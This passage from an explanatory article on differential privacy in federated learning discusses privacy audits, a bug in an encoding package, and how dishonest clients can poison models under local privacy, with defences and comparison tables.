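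The audit also found a bug in a Python package's version of unary encoding, the method from which LATENT's developers adapted their proof. The package first turned some zeros into ones, then set the bit for the true choice to 1 with the correct probability. When the second step gave 0, the package failed to clear any 1 left by the first, so the true choice showed up too often. For the optimised version of the method at a stated ε of 0.5, the bit would be 1 about 69% of the time instead of 50%, which gives a true ε of about 1.3. The package's developers fixed the bug after Arcolezi and Gambs contacted them.

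Audits can't measure very large budgets. Even if the attacker never makes a mistake, 10,000 trials can show only that ε is at least 7.4, and a million trials only that it is at least 12. An audit could therefore show that LATENT exceeds its stated ε of 0.5, but not that its worst-case ε is about 263,000.

### Auditing randomised gradients

*Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations* (Matsumoto, Liew and colleagues, 2022) audits a local method in which the phone sends a random direction in place of its true gradient. The direction lies in the same half of the sphere as the gradient with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 98.2% at ε = 4. The method works like PrivUnit with a cap that covers half of the sphere.

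The attacker in this audit knew two candidate gradients and guessed which one had produced the message. When both came from ordinary images of handwritten digits, the measured ε was only 0.94 at a stated ε of 4. When the researchers made one gradient the exact opposite of the other, the measured ε was 3.99. An attacker who saw only the updated network did worse than one who also saw the message. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that a larger ε could be reasonable if a secure aggregator hides the messages or something prevents clients from tampering with gradients.

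The low figure of 0.94 for ordinary gradients is partly due to the attacker guessing every time. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular and both have the maximum length. At ε = 4, a message lands in the first gradient's half of the sphere and outside the second's about 49% of the time if it came from the first gradient, but only 0.9% of the time if it came from the second. An attacker who guessed only in those cases would measure the full ε of 4. The method randomises shorter gradients more heavily, so real gradients may be safer than this, but 0.94 is not a limit on what the server can learn.

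### Why false reports do more damage under local privacy

With a trusted curator, a participant who wants to spoil the result, rather than learn someone's data, can only lie about their own data. Under local differential privacy, they can use a hacked phone to skip the randomiser and send whatever message does the most damage.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains why false messages can distort results under local differential privacy. Each private message barely depends on the data, so the server has to magnify small differences between messages to estimate anything, which also magnifies the effect of false messages.

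Suppose 600 of 60,000 phones are dishonest and want to inflate the number of tumours. If they lie about their data, they add 600 tumours to the estimate under either approach. If they instead skip the randomisation in randomised response and always send "yes", each adds 2.54 tumours at ε = 0.5, for a total of about 1,525. The total grows as privacy gets stronger, reaching about 6,300 at ε = 0.1.

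Cheu and colleagues prove that every one-round local protocol is vulnerable to participants who send arbitrary messages instead of following the protocol. When each person holds a single bit, these participants can cause an error roughly 1/ε times as large as they could by following the protocol with false data. When each person chooses from d options, the factor grows to roughly √d/ε. With 10,000 options and ε = 0.5, about 0.5% of participants could make the estimated frequencies useless, ignoring constants and logarithms.

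For gradients, the best-designed protocols keep the factor near 1/ε, but popular protocols can be much worse. With PrivUnit at ε = 8 and a gradient of a million numbers, every honest message has length about 365, but the messages mostly cancel because they point in different directions. If 600 dishonest phones all sent messages pointing in the same direction, they would shift the average by about 3.65, although the true average can be no longer than 1. The server couldn't detect them by length, because honest messages are just as long. A trusted curator who clips each gradient to length 1 would limit the same 600 people to a shift of 0.02.

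The central guarantee also directly limits a dishonest participant's influence on the model, because it covers any record, genuine or not. The local guarantee sets no such limit, because it assumes that the phone runs the randomiser.

### Poisoning a deep network

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested these attacks on image classifiers. Two of the 20 clients were dishonest. They trained their copies of the network to increase its errors, then either followed the clipping and noise rules or ignored them. In the strongest version, they also estimated the honest clients' updates and chose updates that would outweigh the honest ones.

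The table shows the error rate of the final network. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| What clients randomise | Dataset | No attack | Attackers follow the noise rules | Strongest attack, ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, ε = 13 | MNIST | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Gradients, ε = 13 | Fashion-MNIST | 22.4% | 55.9% | 90.0% |
| Gradients, ε = 85 | CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% |
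| Weights, ε = 2.5 | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 53.5% | 84.8% |

Each gradient budget covers one photograph. The ε of 2.5 in the last row applies to each weight separately. The network is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, so the worst-case total ε for one round is about 28 million.

Two dishonest clients out of 20 could ruin every network tested by Wang and colleagues. The experiments don't show how much of the damage local noise caused, because the researchers didn't run the same attacks without noise and even attackers who followed the noise rules did serious harm. Attackers who ignored the rules did more harm, which fits the theory.

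The researchers also tried two defences that servers use in ordinary federated learning. One keeps only the updates closest to the others, and the other drops the highest and lowest values for each weight. The first worked fairly well against simple attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, it held the error rate to 30.6% when three dishonest clients reversed their gradients but followed the noise rules. Stronger attackers could intercept the honest clients' messages and shape their own to pass the filters. With three such attackers among the 20 clients, the error rate passed 60% under the first defence when clients randomised their gradients, and rose as high as 90% on MNIST under the second.

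Recovering from such an attack is also harder under local privacy, because honest clients can't train again once they have used up their privacy budgets.

### Which attacker each approach stops

The table assumes a valid randomiser and a small ε that covers the whole record and all rounds of training.

| Attacker | Central differential privacy | Local differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Insider or thief at the server | No protection, because the server holds the raw data | ε limits what the attacker can learn, even if the server alters the network |
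| User of the released network | ε limits what the user can learn | ε limits what the user can learn, and the combined noise often gives further protection |
| Malicious participant | Can submit false data, but clipping and noise limit the effect | Can send false messages, which distort the result much more |

Secure aggregation needs much less noise than the local approach, so false messages do less damage. But the masks hide individual updates, so the server can't filter out suspicious ones. The protocol therefore needs a cryptographic check that each update is within the allowed length. Without it, a single participant could ruin the round by sending an enormous update.
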